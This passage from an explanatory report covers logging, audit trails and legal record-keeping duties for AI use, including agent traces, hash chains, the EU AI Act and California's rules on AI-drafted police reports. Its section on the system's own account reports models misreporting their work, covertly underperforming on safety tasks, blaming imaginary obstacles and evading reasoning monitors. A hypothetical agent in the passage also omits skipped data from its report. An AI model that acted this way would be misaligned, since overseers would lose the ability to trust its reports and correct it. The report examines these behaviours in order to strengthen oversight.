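With the strong record, a councillor who opposes the closure could look up any of the 24 claims, redo the traffic sum, or ask the residents how they did their count. The councillor could judge whether four minutes a claim is plausible, and whether Hussain was free to disagree with Doyle. The councillor could also object that the prompt doesn't mention air quality. Hussain wrote down what he didn't do, so the councillor can see that nobody read nine of the documents in full and that the summary may omit something from them.

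A strong record can still be false. Hussain might have spent ten minutes checking and recorded 95. But his record gives details that others can check, and if claim 17 doesn't match its page, he either missed the error or didn't check the claim.

### Which outputs deserve a record?

Fixing the spelling in an email should not require filling in eleven fields. Weaver and colleagues propose that researchers disclose AI use when it substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise substantively influences the research or how they report it. The test is whether a peer would reasonably need to know about the use to understand or assess the work. Spellchecking, polishing and formatting generally don't need disclosure, although many small uses can add up to a substantive one.

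Opinions differ on how much to disclose. A comment on Jones (2026), in *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines, the devil is in the details*, quotes an account of a research integrity conference where the organisers proposed that researchers disclose AI-generated ideas even when they had used none of them. Dozens of people stood under "strongly disagree" and a few under "strongly agree". The comment also quotes Adya Misra, who thinks readers need to know only that the authors used AI and take responsibility, and that the rest seems a waste of time. This is roughly the weak record, which is easier to defend for a scientific article, whose readers usually have a methods section and sometimes the data, than for an internal briefing, whose readers have only the briefing.

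For an organisation, a sensible division might be as follows:

- **No record:** rewording, spelling, formatting, and anything else that leaves the substance alone.
- **One line** (tool, date, purpose and how someone checked it): a translated email from a supplier, a short piece of code that a colleague will test, or a summary that helps someone decide which report to read first.
- **A full record:** anything that feeds a decision about a person, public money or safety, anything the organisation will publish as fact, and anything that outsiders are likely to challenge.

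Under the AQuA Book's factors, a borderline case warrants more checking when a decision depends heavily on one analysis, when the method is new or complex, or when the public will feel the effects. The Mill Lane summary meets at least two of these conditions. A tight deadline does not justify an exemption, because quick one-off pieces of work often feed into important policy decisions, as the *Frequently Asked Questions* page for government analysts points out.

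Thorough checking can also shorten the record. The FRC accepts that an audit team may document less about a research tool if it has traced all the tool's outputs back to the cited sources, because it then matters less that AI found them. When many teams use the same tool, a firm can describe it once in a central record and keep only the case-specific details in each file. A bank that scores 10,000 loan applications with one system can explain once why it chose that system.

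An output can also move into a more serious category of use. Pickering might have asked for the summary for her own background reading, which needs a one-line record at most, and then pasted it into the committee report a month later. Whoever changes the use should complete the record at that point, which they can do properly only if the prompt and reply still exist.

The obvious objection is that the writing costs more than the AI saves. For small tasks this is correct. The *LLM Usage Documentation Form* asks staff to complete it every time they use a language model for work. Someone who does so 20 times a day, at five minutes a form, would spend 100 minutes on forms, and would probably soon stop or start filling them in from memory. (Five minutes may be optimistic. Wahle and colleagues put their card at less than that, but they give no measurements.)

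The calculation is different for larger tasks. Suppose a summary would take Pickering 15 hours by hand. With the assistant, she spends an hour prompting and editing, Hussain spends two hours and 25 minutes checking the summary, and the record takes 25 minutes to write. The council saves about 11 hours, even after counting the time spent on the record.

If reconstructing the story without a record would take three working days, or about 1,350 minutes, then spending those 25 minutes on each record saves time overall when people later need more than about one record in 54 (1,350 ÷ 25). The chance that someone will need the record is surely higher than that for a contested road closure, and close to zero for a reworded email. The calculation leaves out the errors that people catch while writing the record, and the evidence that later work cannot recover, such as the police officer's discarded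 notes.

A better version of the objection is that requiring records makes them longer but not better. Commenters raised this concern when the PCAOB drafted AS 1215, fearing that auditors would have to write up every conversation and passing thought. The PCAOB responded by requiring records of the procedures, evidence and final conclusions, but not of interim conclusions or most conversations. Under a similar rule for AI outputs, Pickering could leave out her first four prompts if she discarded the replies, unless one of them contradicted the summary she sent to the committee.

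## How can an organisation know what the system did?

The conversation that Joan Pickering saved in the Mill Lane project folder contains her prompt and the assistant's reply. It doesn't show whether the assistant opened all eleven documents, or read to the end of the ones it opened. Pickering can't supply this from memory, because none of it appeared on her screen. Only the software that ran the assistant could have recorded it, and only if somebody had turned on recording beforehand.

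Often nobody has recorded what the system did. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list missing system logs among the main organisational obstacles to auditing AI. They add that developers in a fast-moving industry, often working on several projects at once, tend to treat documentation as optional.

### What software can log from one model call

An office assistant rarely passes a user's words straight to the model. The software around the model adds instructions of its own, may search for relevant passages, and then sends the whole bundle. A logging component at this point can copy the bundle on its way out and the reply on its way back, without anyone having to remember to do so. A useful entry for one call contains the following:

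| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time and call number | Puts events in order and ties them to the output record |
| User | Identifies the account that sent the request |
| Model and exact version | A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes |
| Settings | For example, how much randomness the software allows in the reply |
| Instructions | The user's prompt, plus any that the provider or the IT department put in front of it |
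| Retrieved documents | Which passages, from which version of each document, and where the software cut them |
| Output | The full reply, before anyone edited it |
| Errors | Files that would not open, searches that timed out |

Instructions that users never see are easy to forget. Suppose an IT officer had told the council's assistant to keep every summary under two pages. That could explain why Pickering's summary left out the fire service's request for removable bollards, and neither she nor Hussain would have known to look for the instruction.

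The log should also cover changes to the system itself. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI suggests that agencies record who modified a system, under what authority and why.

### One agent task, line by line

An *agent* is a model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. One request can lead to dozens of model calls, so the log needs to link them. A task's *trace* is the ordered sequence of its linked log entries.

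Suppose that Priya Shah, in the council's housing department, gives an agent this task in October: "Work out the average wait for repairs completed from July to September and put it on the public dashboard." The trace might look like this:

| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Request | Shah's wording, model version, settings |
| 09:14:05 | Model call | Chooses to query the repairs database |
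| 09:14:06 | Tool call: database | Text of the query; returns 96 repairs |
| 09:14:11 | Model call | Writes a short program to average the waits |
| 09:14:13 | Tool call: run program | 11 days, from 84 repairs; 12 rows skipped, date format not recognised |
| 09:14:17 | Model call | Requests approval to publish "11 days" |
| 09:14:25 | Approval | Owen Price, team leader, approves |
| 09:14:26 | Tool call: dashboard | Changes the figure from 10 to 11; succeeds |
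| 09:14:29 | Final message | "The average wait was 11 days. I have updated the dashboard." |

Shah sees only the final message, which doesn't mention the twelve skipped repairs. Suppose a roofing contractor who writes the month as a word did all twelve, and those tenants waited 27 days on average. The correct average for all the repairs is then (84 × 11 + 12 × 27) ÷ 96, or 13 days. The trace doesn't contain this figure, but anyone who reads it will know which rows to recheck.

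Even if the program had dropped the rows without reporting it, the trace would contain the program. Shah could run it again on the same 96 repairs and count the rows in the output.

The trace also records that Price approved the figure eight seconds after the request reached him. Before anyone blames him, they should find out what was on his screen. If the approval box displayed "11 days" and nothing about skipped rows, he would have learned nothing more by looking at it for longer. An approval entry should therefore include what the approver saw, as well as the name and the time.

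### Changes and approvals

A trace explains one task, but an investigator looking into a run of bad outputs also needs the system's history. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a ledger that records technical events and human decisions in one sequence, and explains the need for it with two invented scenarios.

In one example, a bank's chatbot answers questions about mortgages. Months after launch, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running that day, what instructions it had, which group of customers it was serving, and who had approved that setup. In practice, the answers would be scattered across configuration files, engineers' tracking tools and email.

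In the other example, an AI assistant drafts visit notes for doctors, and a safety team notices that patients with abnormal test results are getting late follow-up. The team needs to know when anyone changed the note template and how often doctors accepted drafts with almost no edits.

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of software report events such as a new deployment, a changed setting or a blocked reply. People use a short form to add their decisions, which can be approvals, temporary exemptions from a normal control, or formal statements (for example, that the training data was properly licensed). Each decision comes with a name, a reason and a scope. The storage layer adds new entries without changing or deleting old ones. In the use layer, an investigator can filter the entries by model or deployment to get a timeline. An organisation can also use the entries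 to enforce rules, such as requiring a matching approval before any deployment.

The same design partly solves the problem of evidence being split between provider and deployer. A provider that won't share its logs can publish a signed reference to an entry, with a few harmless details such as the version number. The council could then check that its own record and the provider's refer to the same model, without seeing anything confidential.

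Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version and released the code, which is decent evidence that organisations could add such a ledger without rebuilding their systems. They haven't tried it in a real bank or hospital, and they leave for future work whether having a trail changes how people behave. They also say that a sequence of events doesn't establish causes. If follow-up worsened two days after a hospital changed its template, the change might be the cause, but the timing alone wouldn't prove it.

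To protect privacy, the prototype logs a short code calculated from each request and reply, with an optional preview, but not the full text. In the mortgage complaint, the bank could establish which version and settings were live, but it couldn't read what the chatbot told the customer unless it had stored the text elsewhere.

### How a log can reveal later edits

The short code is a *hash*, a kind of fingerprint. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash, so each hash also depends on every earlier entry.

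A toy version can be worked by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. With a starting value of 100, the first entry below gives 100 × 31 + 96 = 3,196, so its fingerprint is 196.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint in the log | Recalculated after someone changes 12 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repairs found: 96 | 196 | 196 |
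| 2 | Rows skipped: 12 | 088 | 076 |
| 3 | Average wait in days: 11 | 739 | 367 |

If somebody changes 12 to 0 to hide the skipped rows, anyone who recalculates the chain will get 076 for the second entry, where the log has 088. If the person who made the change also replaces 088 with 076, the third entry will no longer match. This toy example has only a thousand possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find another entry with the same fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard function called SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible fingerprints. Their checking program recalculates the whole chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

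Somebody who controls the entire file can still defeat a bare chain by recalculating every later fingerprint, which in the toy example means writing in 076 and 367. Deleting the newest entries is easier still, because entries 1 and 2 are still consistent with each other without entry 3. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms nobody has truncated the log, but that holds only if someone outside has a copy of the latest fingerprint. They do list lodging fingerprints with an external timestamping service as an option. Emailing the day's last fingerprint to the auditors every evening would be a cheap substitute.

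Even with that protection, the chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since they were written. If a fault had made the program wrongly log "Rows skipped: 0", the chain would have preserved the error. The chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. If Shah had pasted the repairs into a chatbot on her own phone, the council's log would not show it, and every fingerprint would still match. The member of West Midlands Police who used Copilot without authority might have left a similar gap.

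### Why running the query again is no substitute

When somebody complains, an organisation usually can't find out what a language model did by asking it the same question again, although this approach works for a spreadsheet.

A model writes a reply one fragment at a time, normally picking each fragment at random from the likely candidates, so two runs of the same prompt differ. Users of some products can turn the randomness off, but the replies may still vary. He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), cited in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026), ran one prompt 1,000 times with the randomness at zero and got 80 different replies. The main cause was that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the computer rounds its sums. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the texts diverge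 from there. With modified software, all 1,000 replies were identical but took longer to produce. A council that rents its model probably can't make that change.

The model may also have changed since October. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the new model writes more briefly by default than its predecessors, and that OpenAI suggests developers revisit old instructions such as "be concise". If the council's assistant had moved to the new model, Pickering's old prompt would probably produce a shorter summary with different omissions, and she might not know about the switch.

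The system's sources also change over time. By the time the councillor asked about the nine-day average six months later, staff had presumably finished many of the 40 open repairs. Asking the same question of the same database would have given a different answer, even with a perfectly repeatable model.

Rerunning a query many times can show how often a system makes an error, which is useful for validation, but it is a weak test of what happened on one occasion. If a model invents a football match in 5% of its replies, there is a 36% chance that 20 reruns will produce no invented match (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). An investigator who saw those reruns could easily conclude that the model had not invented a match in the original reply.

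So the evidence has to be saved at the time. Ozturk and Aydiner compared a small model with a larger one in their own laboratory, and the models scored 8.0% and 8.8% respectively. They later found that their scoring program could accept a short number inside a longer one, such as the 6 in 16, but they couldn't correct the scores because they no longer had the outputs.

### Connecting an answer to its evidence

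A trace can list the documents an assistant retrieved without showing which document supports which sentence. Ozturk and Aydiner's Knowledge Layer Model, a proposed record format, would show this by splitting an answer into separate claims and linking each one to a particular version of a particular passage. The record labels each measurement with how it was obtained, and must mark a missing measurement as missing, with a reason, never as zero. For Pickering's summary, the record would have linked the claim about a 69% fall in traffic to the page about Mill Lane, and Hussain might have noticed sooner that the page covered only one road.

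Ozturk founded Nage AI, which makes the system they tested, and Aydiner advises the company. That would normally be a reason to discount good results, but most of the results are bad.

| What they tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into 15 subject areas | 137 of 150 correct |
| Getting the passage that contains the answer into the model's input | Lost in 118 of 221 cases; in none of the 221 after a repair |
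| Scoring how well a source supports a claim, by counting shared words | Contradicted claims scored higher on average (0.89) than supported ones (0.78) |
| Detecting invented material in live answers | Caught 33 of 59 invented answers; wrongly flagged 46 of 137 sound ones |
| Answering from knowledge built into adjusted model weights | 0 of 15 correct |
| Checking one real record from the live system | Passed one check of six, failed three; the other two gave no result |
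| Restoring the evidence behind an answer after an update | Proposed, but never carried out |

The system's search found the right passage in 221 cases, but in more than half of them the software that trims material to fit the model's input cut out the answer. A log of retrieved documents would have listed all 221 passages as if the model had received them. A log therefore needs to record the text that reached the model after any trimming.

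The word-counting result shows that automatic "evidence scores" can mislead. "Traffic rose by 69%" shares almost every word with "traffic fell by 69%", so a program that counts shared words rates the false claim as well supported. Ozturk and Aydiner built a separate detector for contradictions, which caught 52 of 59 in examples they had constructed. It did much worse on live answers, as the table shows, missing nearly half the inventions and wrongly flagging a third of the sound answers.

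The failed production record had a valid signature, but its contents failed the integrity check and it had four unexplained blanks. Two checking programs gave these same results, but the same organisation wrote both, so they may miss the same errors.

Ozturk and Aydiner propose, but did not run, the test that would matter most to an auditor. The tester would try to retrieve the exact passages behind a set of answers straight away, and again after a controlled update. The second attempt matters because an investigation usually begins after the provider has updated something. A retrieval would count only if the version and fingerprint matched, so a newer edition of the same document would fail. Ozturk and Aydiner found no mismatches among the fingerprints of 7,230 stored passages, but this shows only that the database was consistent with itself. They suggest that buyers ask a vendor to restore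 the evidence for an answer that the system gave before its latest update. A council could do that before signing a contract, without special expertise.

A link between a claim and a passage doesn't show that the model used the passage. A model can produce a claim from its training and then attach a plausible source. Rudge suspected something similar of Deloitte's corrected references. Wallat and colleagues (2025) found that up to 57% of citations in the systems they studied were attached in this way. One way to test for this is to change the source and check whether the answer changes to match. When Ozturk and Aydiner changed a value in a document, all five answers they collected used the new value. Five answers are very few, and they didn't finish the planned experiment, but the method is good and any deployer could copy it.

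### The system's own account

Asking the system what it did would be much easier, but its account can be wrong in the same ways as any other output. This applies both to the summary an agent usually produces of its work and to the *written reasoning* many models generate, which is text in which they work through a problem before answering.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the most common deceptions in deployed models as simple, such as pretending to have finished a task. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model did not always accurately report what it had or hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes the system card (OpenAI's own safety report)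 for the two models OpenAI released in November. The models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

This is the fault in Shah's final message, which is hard to catch by reading because a report that omits an obstacle looks just like a report of work that went smoothly. The trace makes the omission easy to catch, because a simple program could pull out every error and skipped row and display them beside the agent's summary, so that Price would see both before approving.

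Agents can also report obstacles that don't exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI researchers saw the model abandon working solutions and blame obstacles that were imaginary or that it had created itself. These were safety research tasks, so the finding may not carry over to office work. One of the researchers, Marcus Williams, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The finding still matters for record-keeping because in most of these sessions the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's automatic monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

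Other tests support the same conclusion. OpenAI measured how often models could alter their written reasoning when instructed to. On reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A model that can alter its reasoning on request may not do so in ordinary use, but if it can change the text that freely and still do the task, the text is a less dependable guide to how it reached its answer. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems no better, since it was more able than GPT-6 Astra to evade monitors of its reasoning in some tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

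In some of the simulated cyberattacks that Financial Express describes, GPT-6 Astra used its tools without writing any reasoning. An investigator would have had no reasoning to read, but could still have followed the whole attack in the log of tool calls, because the software running the tools writes that log, not the model.

Some gaps in an agent's account of its work are unintentional. An agent asked at the end of a long task about its first hour may no longer have the information. During long tasks, models have usually condensed their earlier work to make room, and OpenAI acknowledges that each round of condensing can drop details such as why a fix failed. GPT-6 Astra can keep separate notes in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reduce this loss.

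The system's account is still worth keeping as a lead. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests telling the model to state what it assumed when it carries on without asking, and a checker can start from those assumptions. A checker can accept a statement such as "I searched all eleven documents" if the log shows that eleven files were opened, but should treat it as unconfirmed if there is no log.

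### Privacy, cost and surveillance

A complete log of what people ask an AI system would contain a lot of confidential information. A social worker's prompts might include a child's medical history, and the log would hold a second copy of it, probably less well protected than the case file. Ojewale and colleagues recommend collecting as little personal content as possible, blacking out names, and preferring details such as times and version numbers over the text itself.

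This protects people, but it makes investigation harder. A log with only times and version numbers could not have settled whether Copilot invented the West Ham match. Fingerprints don't help much either, because nobody can turn one back into the text. They don't always protect privacy either, because if the only possible replies are "approve" and "refuse", anyone can calculate both fingerprints and see which one matches. It seems better to decide how much to record based on the stakes. The Australian standard treats capturing inputs and outputs as something an agency can switch on or off, and a council might keep the full text of outputs that feed decisions about people or public money and only basic details for everything else.

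An organisation that does keep the text can put it in a separate store that few people can open. The chained entry then contains only a fingerprint of the text and a pointer to it, so the organisation can delete the text when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. If the text were inside the chain, deleting it would look the same as tampering. The deletion also has to reach every copy. Ozturk and Aydiner concede that removing a document from their live service doesn't show that it has gone from backups and derived files.

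Storage costs less than people tend to expect. If a council makes 10,000 model calls a day and each log entry is 100 kilobytes, which is a lot of text, the log grows by one gigabyte a day. A year's log would fit on an ordinary laptop. Agents produce far more, because each step may send the whole conversation again, but the software can save a repeated document once and refer to it by its fingerprint.

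Reading a log takes more resources than storing it. A busy system generates millions of entries, and Ojewale and colleagues accept that nobody can use them without tools that summarise and search. Continuous monitoring takes even more resources. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20%. A council doesn't need continuous monitoring and can instead store everything in the riskier categories, then read only what a complaint or sample check requires.

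The objection from staff is harder to answer. The log that reveals a skipped row also shows that Price approved a figure in eight seconds, that Shah asked the assistant to explain a basic formula, and when each of them went to lunch. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and they suggest that the system also record every access to the log. An organisation could go further and bar line managers from browsing the log, require a stated reason for each search, and agree with staff in advance that nobody will use approval times in appraisals. These promises depend on the people who enforce them. But if the organisation breaks them, staff who feel watched may move to tools on their own phones, where it has no log.

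But the log can also protect staff. If someone accuses Hussain of never opening the monitoring report, an entry showing that he had it open for 50 minutes is much better evidence than his word.

These records are useful only if they still exist when somebody needs them. The councillor asked about the nine-day average six months later, so a log that the software wiped every 90 days would have been useless. Laws set minimum retention periods for some systems. For the rest, a sensible minimum is the time people have to complain about or appeal against the decision. The organisation also needs a way to suspend deletion when a dispute begins. The Next Web reports that, after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, fifteen American state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its evidence, including any notes its agents had left for future versions of themselves.

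## What do laws require to be recorded and checked?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the logs of some AI systems to be kept for at least six months. Logs kept for only that long would barely have lasted until the councillor asked about the nine-day average.

Laws can settle more than how long to keep a log. The EU's AI Act mostly governs what software must log and who oversees it. A California statute governs only police reports. Rules for the Canadian and US governments mostly govern what officials must do before they switch a system on.

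### The EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as certain police tasks, ranking job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness or deciding on public benefits. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Classification depends largely on the provider's intended purpose, so a general office assistant usually isn't high-risk. A Copilot search like the one in Birmingham would probably not have triggered any of the duties below, even in an EU country.

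Four articles cover most of what a provider or deployer must record and check:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system |
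| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. This is an unusual legal requirement, and it's hard to see how an inspector would test it.

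For most high-risk systems, Article 12 says what the log is for but not which fields it must contain. For example, it doesn't specify whether a bank's credit-scoring log needs the applicant's full details or just the time and the score. Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions, and a company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act is presumed to comply. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been writing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which by 2025 had reached the draft that national members vote on. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules partly because work on standards in general was progressing slowly.

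The EU delayed these duties through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Before the first date, a European bank that keeps no logs of its credit-scoring system is not breaking these four articles, though other laws may still apply.

The Act is much more specific about *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The log must record who verified the match, when each use started and ended, which database was searched, and which input led to the match.

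Suppose a police force searches its custody photographs for a face from a shop's camera. A defence lawyer could learn the names of the two verifiers from the log and ask each what they compared. No other rule discussed here connects a particular output so directly to the people who checked it. But the minimum list doesn't include images that produced no match, so a log containing only the minimum couldn't be used to calculate how often the system misses someone who is in the database.

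However, EU or national law can drop the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider the rule disproportionate. A false match can do the most damage in these fields, and authorities are most likely to want the technology there.

### How Draft One writes a police report

California has taken on the narrower problem of police reports drafted by AI. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, which writes the first version of an officer's report. Prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges, and judges use them to decide whether to hold people in jail.

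Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer drafts a report with the software. When the officer stops recording, the camera's audio is uploaded and transcribed by software. About five minutes later, the officer can start a draft by choosing the recordings and entering the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer picks a length, from about 200 to 800 words, and can speak or type extra details, such as something they saw that nobody mentioned aloud.

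A language model then turns all this into a narrative, with bracketed gaps where information is missing. The officer edits the text, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits it or copies it into the police department's own records system.

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Axon's Draft One did not keep the original draft after the officer copied the text and closed the window, so only the edited report remained. If that report contained a false statement, nothing in the record showed whether the model or the officer had written it. An Axon product manager had said at a public discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices.

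Axon's first answer to this kind of criticism was that the system logs its use. It does, but EFF found that the log recorded little beyond an officer's request for a draft and signature on the acknowledgement. Some departments also had trouble listing their AI-drafted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, who did not require reports to disclose the use of AI, told EFF that they could not search for AI-drafted ones. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure and found more than 3,000 such reports in about four months by searching for the product's name. When a Colorado department struggled to answer a records request, Axon exported a list from its internal tracking.

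Axon's second answer was that police had never kept interim drafts. One of its directors pointed out that an officer using a word processor wouldn't have to save every version. That is reasonable for ordinary drafts, because the same person wrote every version and can testify about them all. It is less convincing when a model wrote the first version, because no one can cross-examine the model. EFF opposes any use of AI to write police reports and judges Axon's motives harshly, but its main factual finding doesn't depend on those views, since Axon's own manager said the same thing.

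### California's SB 524

California's legislature responded with Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025. The bill's sponsor was the state's association of public defenders, and police chiefs and a police officers' association opposed it. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code, and requires the following when AI writes any part of an official report:

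- **Disclosure.** The report must name each AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or partly, either on every page or within the text.
- **Signature.** The officer must verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- **First draft.** The agency must keep the first AI-written draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which video and audio it drew on.

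The bill changed in the legislature, so some summaries of it are wrong. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed required the disclosure on every page and required the AI program itself to keep the audit trail. According to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), the head of the police officers' association said the original bill would have made agencies keep every AI-generated draft, interim and final version. Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing* lists a duty to record who edited the report, but the enacted law does not require this.

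Keeping just the first draft can still help show who introduced an error. EFF gives the example of someone who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that they are listening. Suppose an officer tells a driver, "You've had a few tonight," the driver says "yeah", and the report states that the driver admitted drinking. With the first draft and the recording, a defence lawyer can see whether the model drew that conclusion and the officer failed to catch it, or the officer added it, possibly dishonestly.

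However, comparing the draft with the final report doesn't fully separate the officer's words from the AI's. Draft One doesn't store the extra details that officers speak or type before it generates the draft, although its log shows whether they gave any. If an officer types "hands shaking", the draft might include the sentence "I observed that the driver's hands were shaking." A reviewer comparing the draft with the report would attribute that sentence to the AI, and might conclude that the AI had made it up after finding no basis for it in the audio. Saving what the officer typed would fix this, but the statute doesn't clearly require it. It defines a first draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which may not describe a draft that includes the officer's own words.

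The statute's definition of AI leaves another gap. It covers systems that write reports from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation, so an officer who pasted typed notes into a general chatbot might well fall outside it. This does happen. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) describes litigation in Chicago where a federal judge questioned immigration agents' credibility after evidence emerged that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a report on the use of force. (A California statute on state and local police wouldn't have applied to those agents anyway.)

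### What police and Axon have done since

When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, couldn't comply. Axon later announced a setting, due in December 2025, that keeps the original draft. The setting is off by default, which Axon says gives agencies time to update their policies first. It saves only the unedited draft, which is roughly the minimum the law requires.

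An agency that turns on the option to save drafts can still break the law by accident, because another option deletes each draft along with the recordings behind it. If an agency keeps recordings for three years and reports for ten, it would lose the drafts seven years too early. Axon tells agencies in that position not to use the deletion option. The software also deletes the whole original draft when a court partially seals a case and someone redacts the narrative, unless the agency has saved a copy.

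California's police departments have responded differently. Fresno's police told KVPR that they already had the audit trail and a disclosure on the first page, and were working with Axon on storing first drafts. In December 2025, San Diego's police department told its officers that it had authorised no AI tools for writing reports. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026) reports that by 31 July 2026 the department was asking companies for information about such tools, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million. Los Angeles has signed a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a tool for drafting summaries from body-camera audio. It isn't clear how many agencies have turned on draft retention, and the statute doesn't require them to report it.

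The signature is the easiest requirement to meet without checking the report. Axon offers agencies optional safeguards, including one that inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Phoenix, which is testing Draft One until the end of 2026, puts an error in every draft, according to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026). Removing an inserted error shows that the officer noticed it, but not that they compared the rest of the draft with the recording. The measures Phoenix has announced for its trial include overtime, response times and report-writing time, but not the number of errors in the reports.

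A different safeguard requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but moving words around counts as changing them. Other settings undermine careful checking. An officer can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before having to sign anything. When an agency creates a new category of user, people in it can by default read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the recordings. An officer with those permissions could sign a report without being able to check it against the video.

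Police groups worried about the administrative burden of SB 524. Storing a text file costs very little, but a proper review takes time, which may cancel out the benefit of the tool. The Assembly committee noted that the only randomised trial of AI report writing had found no measurable difference in how long officers took to write reports.

### What happens when a report only discloses AI use

Some states require less than California. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer and requires officers to certify that they checked the report for accuracy, but EFF says California's rule on first drafts goes further. Two November 2026 cases in neighbouring Arizona show what a court can do when it has only a disclaimer and a signature.

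In the first, a state trooper had arrested someone for driving under the influence. The trooper's statement disclosed that an AI tool called Truleo had helped to generate it, and that all the facts came from the officer's own account. Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, released the suspect. He wrote that he could not meaningfully weigh the allegations because he didn't know which of them AI had written, and the officer's original account was not included. In the second case, from the town of Gilbert, the report disclosed the use of Draft One. Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanour charges but gave the evidence limited weight for a similar reason. (He rejected a felony charge too, but because the report didn't show that the alleged victim had feared imminent injury.)

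ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, which reports both cases, quotes Gilbert's police as saying they know of no other commissioner in that court who has raised the issue. One commissioner's orders don't establish how courts will treat these reports. But his objection is sensible, and California's rules would only partly have answered it. He could have asked for the first draft, but perhaps not for what the trooper originally told the software.

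Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office sent police a longer sample disclaimer stating that the officer used AI only for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. An officer who had used Draft One could hardly sign this truthfully, because the model writes the narrative. Even with the longer disclaimer, a judge would have nothing to compare with the report.

### Reviews before launch in Canada and the United States

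Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people, or help officials make them. Before launching one, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire that produces a score from Level I to Level IV. The score determines how much checking the system needs:

| Level | Likely effect of decisions | Peer review | Who makes the final decision |
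|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, easily reversed | None required | The system may |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one expert source | The system may |
| III | High, difficult to reverse | At least one expert source | A person |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | At least two expert sources | A person |

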